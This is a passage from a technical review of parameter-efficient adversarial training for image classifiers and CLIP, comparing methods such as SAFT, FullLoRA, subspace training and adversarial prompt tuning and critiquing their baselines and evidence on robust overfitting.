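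Unlike ordinary adversarial training, Elytra runs the attack only once, against the unpatched network, and then trains the adapter on those fixed images. An adapter trained on AutoAttack images raised ViT-B's accuracy on such images from 73.7% to 97.9% and its accuracy on clean images from 97.7% to 99.0%.

These figures are weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who can compute new perturbations for the patched network. Accuracy under attack is only one point below clean accuracy, which would be extraordinary for such an attacker at a limit of 8/255 and suggests that the test images were also made for the unpatched network. The attack was weak even against the unpatched traffic-sign network, which still classified nearly three quarters of the images correctly. Yuan and colleagues' unprotected networks all scored 0% under AutoAttack at the same limit on CIFAR-10.

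Neddo and colleagues also compared adapters with ordinary fine-tuning in which they froze different numbers of layers. The fewer layers they froze, the better the network did on perturbed images, and with one layer frozen it matched the adapters. The adapters' rank made little difference. At face value, this suggests that freezing original weights reduces robustness and that adding a small adapter prevents the reduction.

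But the comparison covers one attack, one network and one dataset. The training settings also favour the adapters, which had a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate for ordinary fine-tuning. At the lower rate, a network with few trainable layers may have changed too little in 12 epochs, so freezing more layers could look worse because of undertraining.

Combining many patches worked only when each adapter was trained on top of the previous ones. ViT-B kept at least 98% accuracy on clean images and all five kinds of attack image after five patches were added in sequence. When Neddo and colleagues trained the adapters separately and then combined them, pairs worked well against most attacks, but every combination of four lowered ViT-B's clean accuracy below that of the unpatched network. Combining all five lowered it to 59.3%.

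### Adapters after a frozen encoder

FullLoRA places adapters throughout the network, where they can limit a perturbation as it grows. In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead freeze the whole encoder and train only a small projection head after it. The encoders turn images, video, audio and other inputs into vectors in a shared space, and the model predicts the class whose reference vector is most similar to the input's.

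Each head first learns to reproduce the encoder's clean output, then trains on perturbed inputs. In some runs Liao and colleagues train all the head's weights, and in others only rank-8 LoRA adapters inside it. These are results for the UniBind encoder, with heads trained on the classification loss. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255:

| Dataset | Original encoder | Trained head | Head with LoRA |
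|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (images) | 82.9% / 0.3% | 63.8% / 4.7% | 60.5% / 4.1% |
| UCF-101 (video) | 74.3% / 12.5% | 51.1% / 48.7% | 47.4% / 15.9% |
| ESC-50 (audio) | 70.6% / 1.5% | 40.1% / 48.3% | 70.5% / 2.3% |
| ModelNet40 (3D shapes) | 71.8% / 0.0% | 31.0% / 61.5% | 19.4% / 46.9% |

On audio, LoRA preserved clean accuracy but added almost no robustness. On ImageNet, no loss function brought robust accuracy above 5.3%, with or without LoRA. One would expect this if the frozen encoder had already distorted the perturbed images too much for a small head to correct.

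The high scores on other inputs are doubtful. On ModelNet40, the fully trained head was twice as accurate on attacked shapes as on clean ones, and its accuracy under attack rose from 53.4% to 61.5% as the perturbation limit increased from 2/255 to 8/255. A proper attack can't become weaker with a larger limit, because the smaller perturbations are still allowed. Liao and colleagues made the training perturbations in advance, so the head may have learned to recognise traces that the attack leaves for each class. They also didn't adversarially train the whole encoder as a baseline, so the results can't show what is gained or lost by freezing it.

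### Short runs and single checkpoints

None of these three studies measures robust overfitting. Yuan and colleagues trained for 40 epochs and first cut the learning rate after epoch 35, which left only five epochs for the usual decline in robust accuracy to appear. They don't report robust accuracy curves or separate results for the best and last checkpoints. Neddo and colleagues trained each adapter for four epochs. Liao and colleagues trained for up to 30 epochs but used early stopping, which would hide a later decline.

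In FullLoRA's rank experiment, robust accuracy rose with every increase in rank and was highest when all the weights were trainable. This is some indirect evidence that overfitting had not seriously damaged the full-parameter network by epoch 40, since one would otherwise expect the smaller adapters to do better by comparison. In a run this short, limiting the trainable weights reduced robustness.

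A longer run could reverse that order, but a low rank does not guarantee it. Even at rank 8, FullLoRA has about 25 trainable weights for every CIFAR-10 training image, so it may still be able to memorise the training set. To test whether the adapters overfit less, one could train ranks 8 and 64 and the full network for another 100 epochs after the first learning-rate cut and report both checkpoints.

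## SAFT: updating five per cent of the weights

SAFT (sparse adversarial fine-tuning), the method of Wang and colleagues, selects about 5% of the individual weights to update and freezes the rest, whereas LoRA limits the directions in which a weight matrix can change. On ViT-B and CIFAR-10, SAFT was slightly more robust than full-parameter adversarial training and clearly more robust than LoRA. In most of the other experiments, full-parameter training was more robust than SAFT.

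Wang and colleagues suggest that SAFT did well on ViT-B because freezing reduces robust overfitting, but they did not measure overfitting. Two earlier groups measured it in long runs of more restrictive methods, and both found a smaller decline in robust accuracy.

### How SAFT chooses its weights

SAFT starts from a standardly trained transformer. The ViT-B in the main experiments had 96.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% under every attack. The method then has four steps:

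1. Train the network adversarially for one epoch and record the size of each weight's gradient.
2. Average those sizes to give each weight $w_i$ a score:

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left|\frac{\partial\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)}{\partial w_i}\right|$$

3. Make the 5% of weights with the highest scores trainable. The search covers only the four attention matrices and two MLP matrices in each block.
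4. Train those weights adversarially for 40 epochs and keep all the others at their pretrained values.

Unlike CURE's mask, SAFT's stays fixed throughout the fourth step.

The score leaves out the signs of the gradients, so it can rank a weight that hardly moves above one that would move steadily in one direction. For example, a weight with gradients of 0.4, −0.4, 0.4 and −0.4 scores 0.4, although its updates cancel out, while a weight with a constant gradient of 0.2 scores only 0.2.

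Wang and colleagues chose a small budget because a few weights receive most of the gradient. On ViT-B and CIFAR-10, the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total score. They compare this with the 5% expected if all the scores were equal. If the scores were the absolute values of normally distributed numbers, the top 5% would account for about 15%, so the concentration is still unusual. The concentration was similar on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet but weaker in a ResNet-50, where the top 5% accounted for 43%.

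The published number of trainable weights in ViT-B is 3.1 million, which is 3.6% of the network rather than 5%. SAFT restricts its search to a list of matrices, but these hold 84.9 million of the network's 85.2 million weights, and 5% of that is 4.2 million. Taking 5% of only the attention output and MLP matrices would give 3.2 million for ViT-B and 0.8 million for ViT-S, close to the published counts. The search may therefore have missed the query, key and value matrices, which many implementations store as one combined matrix. For Swin-B, however, the published 4.1 million is close to 5% of all the listed matrices.

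### Accuracy against full training and LoRA

The table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy. The last two rows use the TRADES and MART losses instead of the ordinary one.

| Network, dataset and loss | Full-parameter | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.04% / 41.16% | 79.51% / 38.63% | 82.55% / 41.61% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.09% / 40.53% | 75.57% / 34.97% | 78.13% / 38.47% |
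| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 72.00% / 35.92% | 67.29% / 29.85% | 67.37% / 33.20% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 64.14% / 22.58% | 60.78% / 19.76% | 62.60% / 21.80% |
| ViT-B, Tiny-ImageNet | 58.82% / 14.92% | 55.53% / 4.89% | 54.40% / 14.34% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 86.24% / 41.38% | 86.26% / 38.00% | 87.00% / 41.04% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10, MART | 75.91% / 44.73% | 66.66% / 38.00% | 70.68% / 40.50% |

Under AutoAttack, SAFT beat full-parameter training only in the first row, by 0.45 points, or 45 of the 10,000 test images. Wang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so a difference this small could be due to chance. SAFT trailed by 2.1 points on ViT-S, 2.7 on Swin-B and 4.2 with MART. Wang and colleagues suggest that MART, which gives misclassified images more weight, benefits from updating every parameter.

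The PGD-20 results are more favourable to SAFT, which led by 0.8 points on ViT-B and CIFAR-10, and by smaller margins on CIFAR-100, with TRADES and on ResNet-50.

SAFT had lower clean accuracy than full-parameter training in six of the seven rows, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. In the seventh, TRADES, it was 0.8 points higher.

The full-parameter baseline is also weak. Mo and colleagues trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs and reached 85.5% clean accuracy and 48.3% under AutoAttack. The baseline of Yuan and colleagues was equally robust. SAFT's baseline has nearly the same clean accuracy as Mo and colleagues' network but is seven points less robust. One known difference is the learning rate, which was 0.1 in both earlier studies and 0.04 here. Mo and colleagues also had to clip gradients, or cap their overall length, because ViT-B's accuracy otherwise fell to the level of random guessing. Wang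 and colleagues do not list clipping among their settings. The seven-point gap is about 15 times SAFT's lead, so a better-tuned baseline could easily reverse the result.

SAFT's lead over LoRA is larger and more consistent, but some of it may be due to LoRA's learning rate of 0.04, which was probably too low. On Tiny-ImageNet, LoRA reached only 4.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a low-rank update becomes inadequate on harder datasets. However, Yuan and colleagues got 18.4% from LoRA on the same dataset with a learning rate of 5. They used higher-resolution images, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but their result shows that low rank alone does not cause accuracy to collapse.

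Wang and colleagues also tested DoRA, which reached 80.2% clean accuracy and 40.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with ViT-B on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under attack was 1.7 points higher than LoRA's and 1.3 points lower than SAFT's. They take this as further evidence against low-rank updates, but it doesn't settle the question of the learning rate.

### The budget and the choice of weights

Wang and colleagues varied SAFT's budget on ViT-B and CIFAR-10:

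| Weights selected | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.51% | 43.71% | 40.82% |
| 3% | 81.56% | 43.88% | 41.20% |
| 5% | 82.55% | 44.41% | 41.61% |
| 7% | 82.66% | 44.71% | 41.68% |
| 100% | 85.04% | 43.60% | 41.16% |

Updating only 1% of the weights, SAFT came within 0.4 points of full-parameter training under AutoAttack. This network therefore needs very few trainable weights to roughly match full-parameter adversarial training, provided they are the right ones.

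To test the selection rule, they trained four networks with the same budget, schedule and random seed, and changed only how they chose the 5%:

| Selection rule | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| random | 52.32% | 11.92% |
| largest weights | 38.32% | 22.18% |
| largest gradients on clean images | 54.33% | 25.36% |
| largest gradients on perturbed images (SAFT) | 82.55% | 44.41% |

These differences are far too large to be noise. The random-mask result also shows that freezing weights does not by itself preserve clean accuracy. About 95% of that network's weights stayed at values that had given 96.3% clean accuracy, but its clean accuracy still fell by 44 points.

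The random-mask control favours SAFT because, at the same learning rate, the network trains more slowly with a random mask. For a small step, the training loss falls by roughly the learning rate times the sum of the squared gradients of the trainable weights. A random 5% of the weights accounts for about 5% of the sum over all weights. If the gradients at each step are as concentrated as the scores, SAFT's 5% accounts for at least two thirds, so its loss falls at least 13 times as fast at first. The random mask might do much better with a higher learning rate or a longer run.

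The comparison also varies both how many weights are trained in each matrix and which ones. A random mask with the same number of trainable weights in each matrix as SAFT would separate the two effects. If that mask performed as well as SAFT, selecting individual weights would be unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues call the selected weights "robustness-critical" partly because of a second experiment. They took the fully trained network and set 5% of its weights to zero, without retraining:

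| Weights set to zero | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.04% | 43.60% |
| random 5% | 81.83% | 39.48% |
| 5% with the largest accumulated gradients | 29.82% | 3.70% |

The selected weights clearly matter to the network, but a network that misclassifies 70% of clean images is too damaged to reveal much about robustness specifically. Zero is also an arbitrary value, since adversarial training moved these weights from their pretrained values. Restoring those values would show how much of the acquired robustness depends on the selected weights.

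The type of attack has little effect on which weights SAFT selects. When Wang and colleagues scored the weights with AutoAttack, the C&W attack and two versions of PGD, any two of the resulting sets shared 83% to 92% of their weights.

Training changes the ranking much more. By epoch 10, only 56% of the weights SAFT would then have selected were in its original mask. The overlap stayed about the same after that, ending at 58%. The ranking also shifted during full-parameter training. CLAT and SAFER both gained robustness by reselecting layers during training, so SAFT might benefit from updating its mask, but Wang and colleagues did not try this. The result with 1% of the weights supports their argument that a fixed mask is enough if it contains a small core of important weights.

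### Less memory, no speedup

SAFT lowered peak memory on ViT-B from 6.55 GiB with full-parameter training to 5.58 GiB, a saving of 15%, while LoRA used 6.13 GiB. Full-parameter training stores a gradient and a momentum value for every weight, while SAFT stores them only for the trainable weights. This difference explains at most 0.61 GiB of the 0.97 GiB saved, so the rest presumably comes from details of the code, such as temporary copies made by the optimiser. Most of the remaining memory holds the outputs of the network's layers, which SAFT still needs.

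The saving grows with the size of the network and with the number of values the optimiser stores for each weight. For Adam, which stores two, Wang and colleagues calculate savings of 2.2 GiB for a transformer with 304 million weights and 4.5 GiB for one with 632 million.

SAFT saves almost no time per training step (1.11 seconds, against 1.12 for full-parameter training) because it still computes every gradient before discarding most of them. The trainable weights are scattered through the matrices, so ordinary hardware cannot skip the frozen ones efficiently. Wang and colleagues' estimate of 4.84 hours for 40 epochs leaves out the calibration epoch. Including it would make SAFT slightly slower overall than full-parameter training. They suggest selecting whole rows or attention heads to save time.

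### Robust overfitting as an explanation

Wang and colleagues argue that SAFT leads on ViT-B because updating fewer weights acts as regularisation, giving the network less capacity to overfit. But neither the paper nor its appendices include training curves or results for both checkpoints, so this explanation is untested.

The schedule also leaves little time for overfitting because, like the one Yuan and colleagues used, it first cuts the learning rate after epoch 35 of 40. When Mo and colleagues trained ViT-B and Swin-B for 80 epochs instead of 40, robustness did not improve and may have fallen. That gives some reason to expect overfitting in longer runs, but it is little evidence of whether the baseline for SAFT had overfitted by epoch 40.

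The budget experiment is also inconclusive. Robustness rose at every step from 1% to 7%, so if larger budgets cause overfitting, the peak must lie somewhere between 7% and 100%. Runs at 20% and 50% would help to locate it. SAFT may also have traded clean accuracy for robustness, since its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower than with full-parameter training and its robustness 0.45 points higher. Ruling this out would require tuning full-parameter training to the same clean accuracy.

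Results on images from other sources are more interesting. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set for the same ten classes, CINIC-10 includes photographs from ImageNet, and CIFAR-10-C adds noise, blur and other damage to the original test images. These are clean and PGD-20 accuracies for ViT-B trained on CIFAR-10, with "clean" meaning no attack:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CINIC-10 (ImageNet part) | CIFAR-10-C (strongest damage) |
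|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter | 85.04% / 43.60% | 72.80% / 25.05% | 60.62% / 22.54% | 69.58% / 25.21% |
| LoRA | 79.51% / 41.58% | 66.50% / 27.10% | 56.77% / 23.32% | 65.50% / 26.79% |
| SAFT | 82.55% / 44.41% | 70.00% / 28.20% | 59.05% / 24.30% | 68.29% / 27.86% |

SAFT beat full-parameter training by 0.8 points on the usual test set and by 1.8 to 3.2 points on the others. LoRA was two points behind full-parameter training on the usual test set but slightly ahead on the others. Since the two methods restrict training in different ways, the restriction itself may help robustness carry over to new kinds of image.

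Robust overfitting could produce this pattern, but a simpler explanation is that SAFT and LoRA both leave the network closer to its pretrained weights. Those weights come from a much more varied set of photographs than CIFAR-10, so staying close to them could preserve useful features even if full-parameter training had not memorised anything. Overfitting should also lower accuracy on the usual test set, but full-parameter training was still more robust than LoRA there. The margins are also modest. SAFT's lead of 3.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 amounts to about 63 of roughly 2,000 images. Full-parameter training kept the highest clean accuracy on all three sets. Wang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on these sets.

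### Training in 120 directions

Li, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Subspace Adversarial Training*, measured robust overfitting under a much tighter restriction. Their method lets every weight move, but only in a small number of fixed combinations. On CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18, it works as follows:

1. Run ordinary adversarial training for 100 epochs and save the weights twice per epoch. This stops at the first learning-rate cut, before overfitting normally begins.
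2. Find the 120 perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation among the saved weights, using singular value decomposition.
3. Return to the initial weights and train for 40 epochs at a constant learning rate, keeping only the part of each update that lies in those directions.

If the columns of $P$ are the 120 directions, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, P P^{\top} \nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)$$

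For example, suppose a network has two weights, one permitted direction $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and a gradient of $(1,\ 0)$. The gradient has a component of 0.6 along that direction, so the projected gradient is $0.6 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.36,\ 0.48)$. This changes the second weight even though its gradient is zero, whereas a SAFT mask of $(1,\ 0)$ would change only the first weight.

Li and colleagues compared both checkpoints with those of a 200-epoch baseline:

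| Dataset and method | PGD-20, best → last | AutoAttack, best → last |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full-parameter | 51.09% → 42.92% | 47.29% → 41.08% |
| CIFAR-10, subspace | 52.79% → 52.31% | 48.37% → 47.88% |
| CIFAR-100, full-parameter | 26.80% → 19.38% | 22.83% → 18.12% |
| CIFAR-100, subspace | 27.50% → 27.02% | 23.89% → 23.83% |

Training in the subspace removed more than 90% of the decline on both datasets. It also raised the best AutoAttack accuracy by 1.1 points on each, which early stopping alone could not have done. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 80.5%, the same as at the baseline's best checkpoint.

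Li and colleagues explain the result through the gradients of individual training images. In ordinary adversarial training, these gradients grow sharply when overfitting starts, which they interpret as a sign that each image's label is hard to fit. The gradients stayed small when training was restricted to the subspace. This restriction also prevented catastrophic overfitting. With a one-step attack, ordinary training ended with 0% accuracy under 50-step PGD, while subspace training ended with 47.9%.

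Subspace training may also limit robust overfitting because its learning rate never falls, and robust overfitting usually begins after the rate is cut. The permitted directions also allow the network to move close to the average of the saved checkpoints. This could contribute to the higher peak, since weight averaging often raises robustness even when updates are unrestricted. Averaging those same checkpoints would be a useful control.

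The method also uses more information than the number 120 suggests. The directions came from training all the weights for 100 epochs, so they already contain much of what the network learned before overfitting began. Using 120 random directions would restrict training very differently.

### Removing weights instead of freezing them

In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a mask like SAFT's but set the weights outside it to zero, which makes the final network smaller. Zeroed weights can't supply features as frozen pretrained weights can, so these experiments test the effect of reducing the network's total capacity.

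They proposed two main ways of choosing which weights to keep. Robust Bird trains briefly on clean images and, after each epoch, marks the smallest weights for removal. Once the marked set stops changing much, it removes those weights, resets the others to their initial values, and starts adversarial training. Flying Bird begins with a random mask and revises it every 2,000 updates, removing the smallest weights and restoring those with the largest gradients. An extended version, Flying Bird+, removes more weights when the gap between robust accuracy on training and validation images widens, a sign of overfitting.

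Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. With all its weights, PGD-20 accuracy fell from 51.10% at the best checkpoint to 43.61% at the last. The smaller networks gave these results:

| Method | 80% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| random removal | 49.32% → 43.97% | 47.09% → 44.97% | 45.64% → 44.18% |
| smaller ordinary network | 49.04% → 44.18% | 46.81% → 45.48% | 45.99% → 44.55% |
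| Robust Bird | 50.18% → 46.10% | 49.09% → 46.56% | 47.53% → 46.48% |
| Flying Bird+ | 51.70% → 47.51% | 50.88% → 49.27% | 49.37% → 48.84% |

Reducing capacity limits robust overfitting, even when the weights to remove are chosen at random. Removing 90% of them this way shrank the decline between the peak and the last checkpoint from 7.5 points to 2.1. But it also lowered the peak by four points, so the last checkpoint was only 1.4 points better than the full network's. Flying Bird+ kept nearly the same peak and ended 5.7 points higher, which shows how much the choice of weights matters.

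No method in the table finished above the full network's best checkpoint, so stopping the full network early would still have given higher robust accuracy. The pattern was similar under AutoAttack at 80% removal, where Flying Bird+ fell from 47.1% to 44.1% and the full network fell from 47.4% to 41.6%. Removing weights did not always reduce the decline. In a VGG-16, Robust Bird at 80% removal lost 6.0 points, while the full network lost 5.6.

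These results make Wang and colleagues' explanation plausible, but they also suggest that SAFT's budget may be too large to prevent robust overfitting. A ResNet-18 with 80% of its weights removed still lost four to five points in a 200-epoch run. It had about 2.2 million weights left, fewer than the 3.1 million that SAFT trains in ViT-B. Even with a 1% budget, SAFT trains at least a dozen weights for every CIFAR-10 training image.

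## Adversarial prompt tuning: overfitting with very few trainable parameters

Adversarial prompt tuning trains far fewer parameters than SAFT. It trains a few input vectors, often 8,192 parameters in total, and freezes all of the model's own weights. The model is usually CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes.

A prompt can overfit even with so few trainable parameters. In experiments in *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), prompts trained on half of a dataset's classes usually left CLIP less robust on the other half than a hand-written prompt did. The paper's method, ADAPT, recovers most of the lost robustness, largely by keeping the trained prompt close to the hand-written one.

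### Classifying images with text

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns an image $x$ into a vector $z(x)$, and a text encoder, which turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector $t_c$ for the class $c$. The more closely the two vectors align, the more probable the class:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(z(x),\, t_c)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(z(x),\, t_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities. A class is only a piece of text, so adding its name is enough to include it among CLIP's possible predictions.

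Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors. Their method, APT (adversarial prompt tuning), repeats three steps:

1. Put 16 trainable vectors in front of each class name and run the text encoder.
2. Attack the training images with PGD, using the current prompt.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images and update only the 16 vectors.

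In the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, each vector has 512 numbers, so 16 vectors have $16 \times 512 = 8{,}192$ trainable parameters, and about 150 million parameters are frozen.

APT freezes the image encoder, so an attack can move the image vector as far as before. Training can only change the class vectors so that the class scores depend less on the directions in which the image vector moves most. Suppose the correct class's vector minus another's is $(1,\ 1)$, the image vector is $(0.3,\ 0.3)$, and an attack can lower its first coordinate by 0.1 and its second by 0.5. The attack cuts the correct class's lead from 0.6 to 0. If training changes the difference to $(1,\ 0.2)$, the lead falls only from 0.36 to 0.16, so the prediction stays correct.

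Adversarial prompt tuning (APT) works only if some directions in the image encoder's feature space are stable under attack. Li and colleagues found that APT did not improve robustness, and sometimes collapsed, when the image encoder had only standard training. They therefore used TeCoA, a CLIP image encoder whose parameters had all been adversarially trained on ImageNet. With 16 training images per class and a perturbation limit of 4/255, APT then raised average robust accuracy on 11 datasets from 10.3% to 20.2% and clean accuracy from 33.0% to 51.1%.

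They also tried giving each class its own 16 vectors, which multiplies the budget by the number of classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy:

| Training images per class | Shared vectors | Separate vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.1% / 11.4% | 28.1% / 8.1% |
| 4 | 41.8% / 15.2% | 41.9% / 14.4% |
| 16 | 51.1% / 20.2% | 54.2% / 20.7% |
| all (100 for ImageNet) | 54.9% / 24.8% | 59.4% / 27.0% |

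With one image per class, separate vectors did worse than the hand-written prompt, but with many images they did best. *MoAPT* (2025), which trains several prompts instead of one, also gained more over its baseline with full training sets (2.2 points under PGD) than with 16 images per class (0.7 points). A parameter budget that works with a large training set can therefore be too large for a small one.

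### The base-to-new test

All those results are for classes the prompt was trained on. The base-to-new test splits a dataset's classes into two halves, base and new. The prompt is trained on 16 images of each base class. The same trained vectors are then placed before the new classes' names, and PGD attacks test images from both halves. This test can't be used with separate vectors for each class, because the new classes have no trained vectors.

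*Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies the test to FAP, which trains prompts for both encoders. With perturbations limited to 1/255, FAP's robust accuracy was 38.1% on base classes and 21.9% on new ones. This gap doesn't prove overfitting, since the new classes might be harder or the prompt might help them less.

Chen and colleagues include a more useful reference, the same robust encoder with a hand-written prompt. These are their averages over ten datasets for the larger ViT-L/14 model, with a limit of 4/255 and a 100-step PGD attack. Each cell again gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy:

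| Prompt | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| hand-written | 49.30% / 35.48% | 54.09% / 40.04% |
| APT | 75.98% / 59.94% | 44.68% / 32.47% |
| ADAPT | 76.28% / 61.22% | 50.26% / 38.01% |
| FAP | 72.21% / 58.66% | 50.81% / 38.78% |
| ADAPT with prompts for both encoders | 72.01% / 57.70% | 54.21% / 40.83% |

APT gained 24.5 points of robust accuracy on the base classes and lost 7.6 on the new ones. ADAPT recovered 5.5 of those 7.6 points, but the hand-written prompt still did better on new classes. Chen and colleagues rank methods by the harmonic mean of the four accuracies, and both APT and ADAPT rank above the hand-written prompt because of their gains on base classes.

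The ranking was similar under AutoAttack with ViT-B/32. Robust accuracy on new classes was 13.2% with the hand-written prompt, 8.6% with APT, 12.6% with ADAPT and 13.8% with ADAPT's two-encoder version.

### A different kind of overfitting

Rice and colleagues measured robust overfitting as a decline in robustness on new images of the classes used in training. Chen and colleagues use the term "robust generalization overfitting" when robustness does not carry over to other classes.

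On Caltech101, a dataset of photographed objects, APT's robust test loss stayed stable on base classes during training but rose on new ones. The gap between robust and clean loss also widened only on the new classes. This pattern appeared at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and in runs of 50 to 200 epochs. Because these results measure loss rather than accuracy, part of the rise could come from more confident mistakes. Ordinary early stopping would miss the problem because it monitors held-out images of the base classes, where the loss stayed stable.

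Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to "pseudo-robust" features, shortcuts that counter the attack's perturbation patterns on base classes but don't transfer. Their accuracy figures, however, suggest that APT's robust accuracy fell mostly because it recognised fewer new-class images even without an attack. Judging by the averages on ViT-L/14, 74% of the new-class images that the hand-written prompt classified correctly were still classified correctly under attack, compared with 73% for APT and 76% for ADAPT. On EuroSAT, a ten-class set of satellite images, APT's clean accuracy with ViT-B/32 was only 12.0% on the five new classes, below the 20% expected from guessing.

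One of their analyses also suggests this. On DTD, a dataset of textures, they split each image vector into a part that was useful for the base classes and a remainder. The remainder did better on new classes, with 30.6% clean and 15.0% robust accuracy against 22.5% and 10.7%. But the share of correct predictions that stayed correct under attack was nearly equal, at 49% and 47%. This is evidence of features specific to the base classes rather than to the attack. Training a prompt on clean images with the same robust encoder would help to distinguish these explanations. If robustness on new classes fell just as far, adversarial training would not be the cause.

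### How ADAPT works

ADAPT trains extra "decoy" prompts to pick up the shortcuts, and pushes the prompt it will actually use, the target prompt, away from them. For each batch of images, it does the following:

1. Attack the images using the target prompt.
2. Choose one of two decoy prompts at random. Train it to classify the perturbed images while making its class vectors less similar to those of the hand-written prompt.
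3. Train the target prompt on the same images with the loss

$$L = \ell_{\mathrm{adv}} + \beta\,\|t - t_H\|_1 + \lambda \cos^2(\bar t,\ \bar t_d)$$

Here $t$ and $t_H$ are the class vectors of the target and hand-written prompts, and $\bar t$ and $\bar t_d$ are the averages of the target's and the decoy's class vectors. The semantic loss, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the target near the hand-written prompt. The orthogonal loss, weighted by $\lambda$, is zero when the two averages are perpendicular. The decoys aren't needed after training, so ADAPT classifies images as quickly as APT. Training on ImageNet took longer, at 9.7 hours for ADAPT and 5.8 for APT.

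Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with points that have a meaningful coordinate and a shortcut coordinate. The two base classes centre on $(1.5,\ 3)$ and $(-1.5,\ -3)$, so the shortcut separates them more widely. The new data reverse the shortcut, so the first class centres on $(1.5,\ -3)$. A classifier with weights $(1,\ 2)$ misclassifies that centre with a score of $-4.5$, while one with weights $(1,\ 0)$ classifies it correctly with a score of $1.5$.

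The orthogonal loss doesn't guarantee this outcome, because it compares averages over classes. Suppose the decoy's average points along the shortcut direction, $(0,\ 1)$, and the target's class vectors are $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $(0.6,\ -0.8)$. Their average, $(0.6,\ 0)$, is perpendicular to the decoy's, so the loss is zero even though the target separates its classes entirely by the shortcut.

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on errors for new classes. It assumes that image vectors divide into a meaningful part and a shortcut part, and that the hand-written class vectors lie wholly in the meaningful part. If those vectors classify the meaningful part with a margin of at least $\gamma$ on all but a fraction $\zeta$ of images, the target's error is at most $\zeta$ whenever

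$$\gamma > 2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{sem}} + 2B\,\varepsilon_U$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{sem}}$ is the target's largest distance from the hand-written class vectors, $\varepsilon_U$ is the largest shortcut component in any of the target's class vectors, and $B$ bounds the shortcut component of an image vector. The hand-written prompt satisfies this condition most easily because both of its $\varepsilon$ terms are zero. The theorem therefore gives a reason to stay near the hand-written prompt, but no reason to expect better results than that prompt achieves.

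### What each part contributes

The ablations used ViT-B/32 and all 11 datasets, again with a limit of 4/255:

| Prompt | New classes: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| hand-written | 42.16% / 16.14% |
| APT | 30.13% / 10.96% |
| ADAPT | 38.98% / 15.65% |
| without the semantic loss | 34.14% / 12.54% |
| without the orthogonal loss | 37.52% / 13.16% |
| without pushing decoys from the hand-written prompt | 38.25% / 14.99% |
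| without the decoy pool | 36.43% / 14.75% |

Accuracy on base classes hardly changed in any of these runs. The decoys can't influence the target without the orthogonal loss, so the run without it is effectively APT plus the semantic loss. That run achieves more than four fifths of ADAPT's gain over APT in clean accuracy and nearly half of its gain in robust accuracy. The decoys add more to robust accuracy (2.5 points) than to clean accuracy (1.5 points), which is the best evidence for Chen and colleagues' explanation.

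The last row is puzzling because removing every decoy should give the same method as removing the orthogonal loss, but the robust accuracies differ by 1.6 points. "Without the pool" may mean that one decoy remains. If it means that none remain, results vary enough between runs to cast doubt on the smaller differences.

A control that needs less compute would be to average APT's class vectors with the hand-written ones, much as RiFT mixes old and new weights. That would show how much of ADAPT's gain comes just from staying closer to the starting prompt.

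### Few classes, few images

The 8,192 parameters look less tiny beside the number of training images. These are robust accuracies on new classes with ViT-B/32, assuming an even split of the classes:

| Dataset | Training images | Parameters per image | Hand-written | APT | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 80 | 102 | 22.36% | 5.33% | 26.56% |
| DTD | 384 | 21 | 18.48% | 10.75% | 15.22% |
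| Caltech101 | 800 | 10 | 54.37% | 42.03% | 51.42% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 3,184 | 2.6 | 10.84% | 6.97% | 9.07% |
| ImageNet | 8,000 | 1.0 | 13.67% | 12.47% | 13.71% |

On DTD, the ratio is about the same as for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with nine tenths of its weights frozen. APT's loss was largest on EuroSAT, which has only five base classes, and smallest on ImageNet, which has 500. The ImageNet result is a weaker test, though, because TeCoA had already trained the encoder on all 1,000 classes. The pattern did not hold on two datasets of cars and aircraft, where APT slightly improved robustness on new classes, from very low starting points.

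ADAPT's average gain over APT in robust accuracy on new classes is 4.7 points, but about 40% of that comes from one dataset, EuroSAT. Without EuroSAT, the average gain is about 3.0 points.

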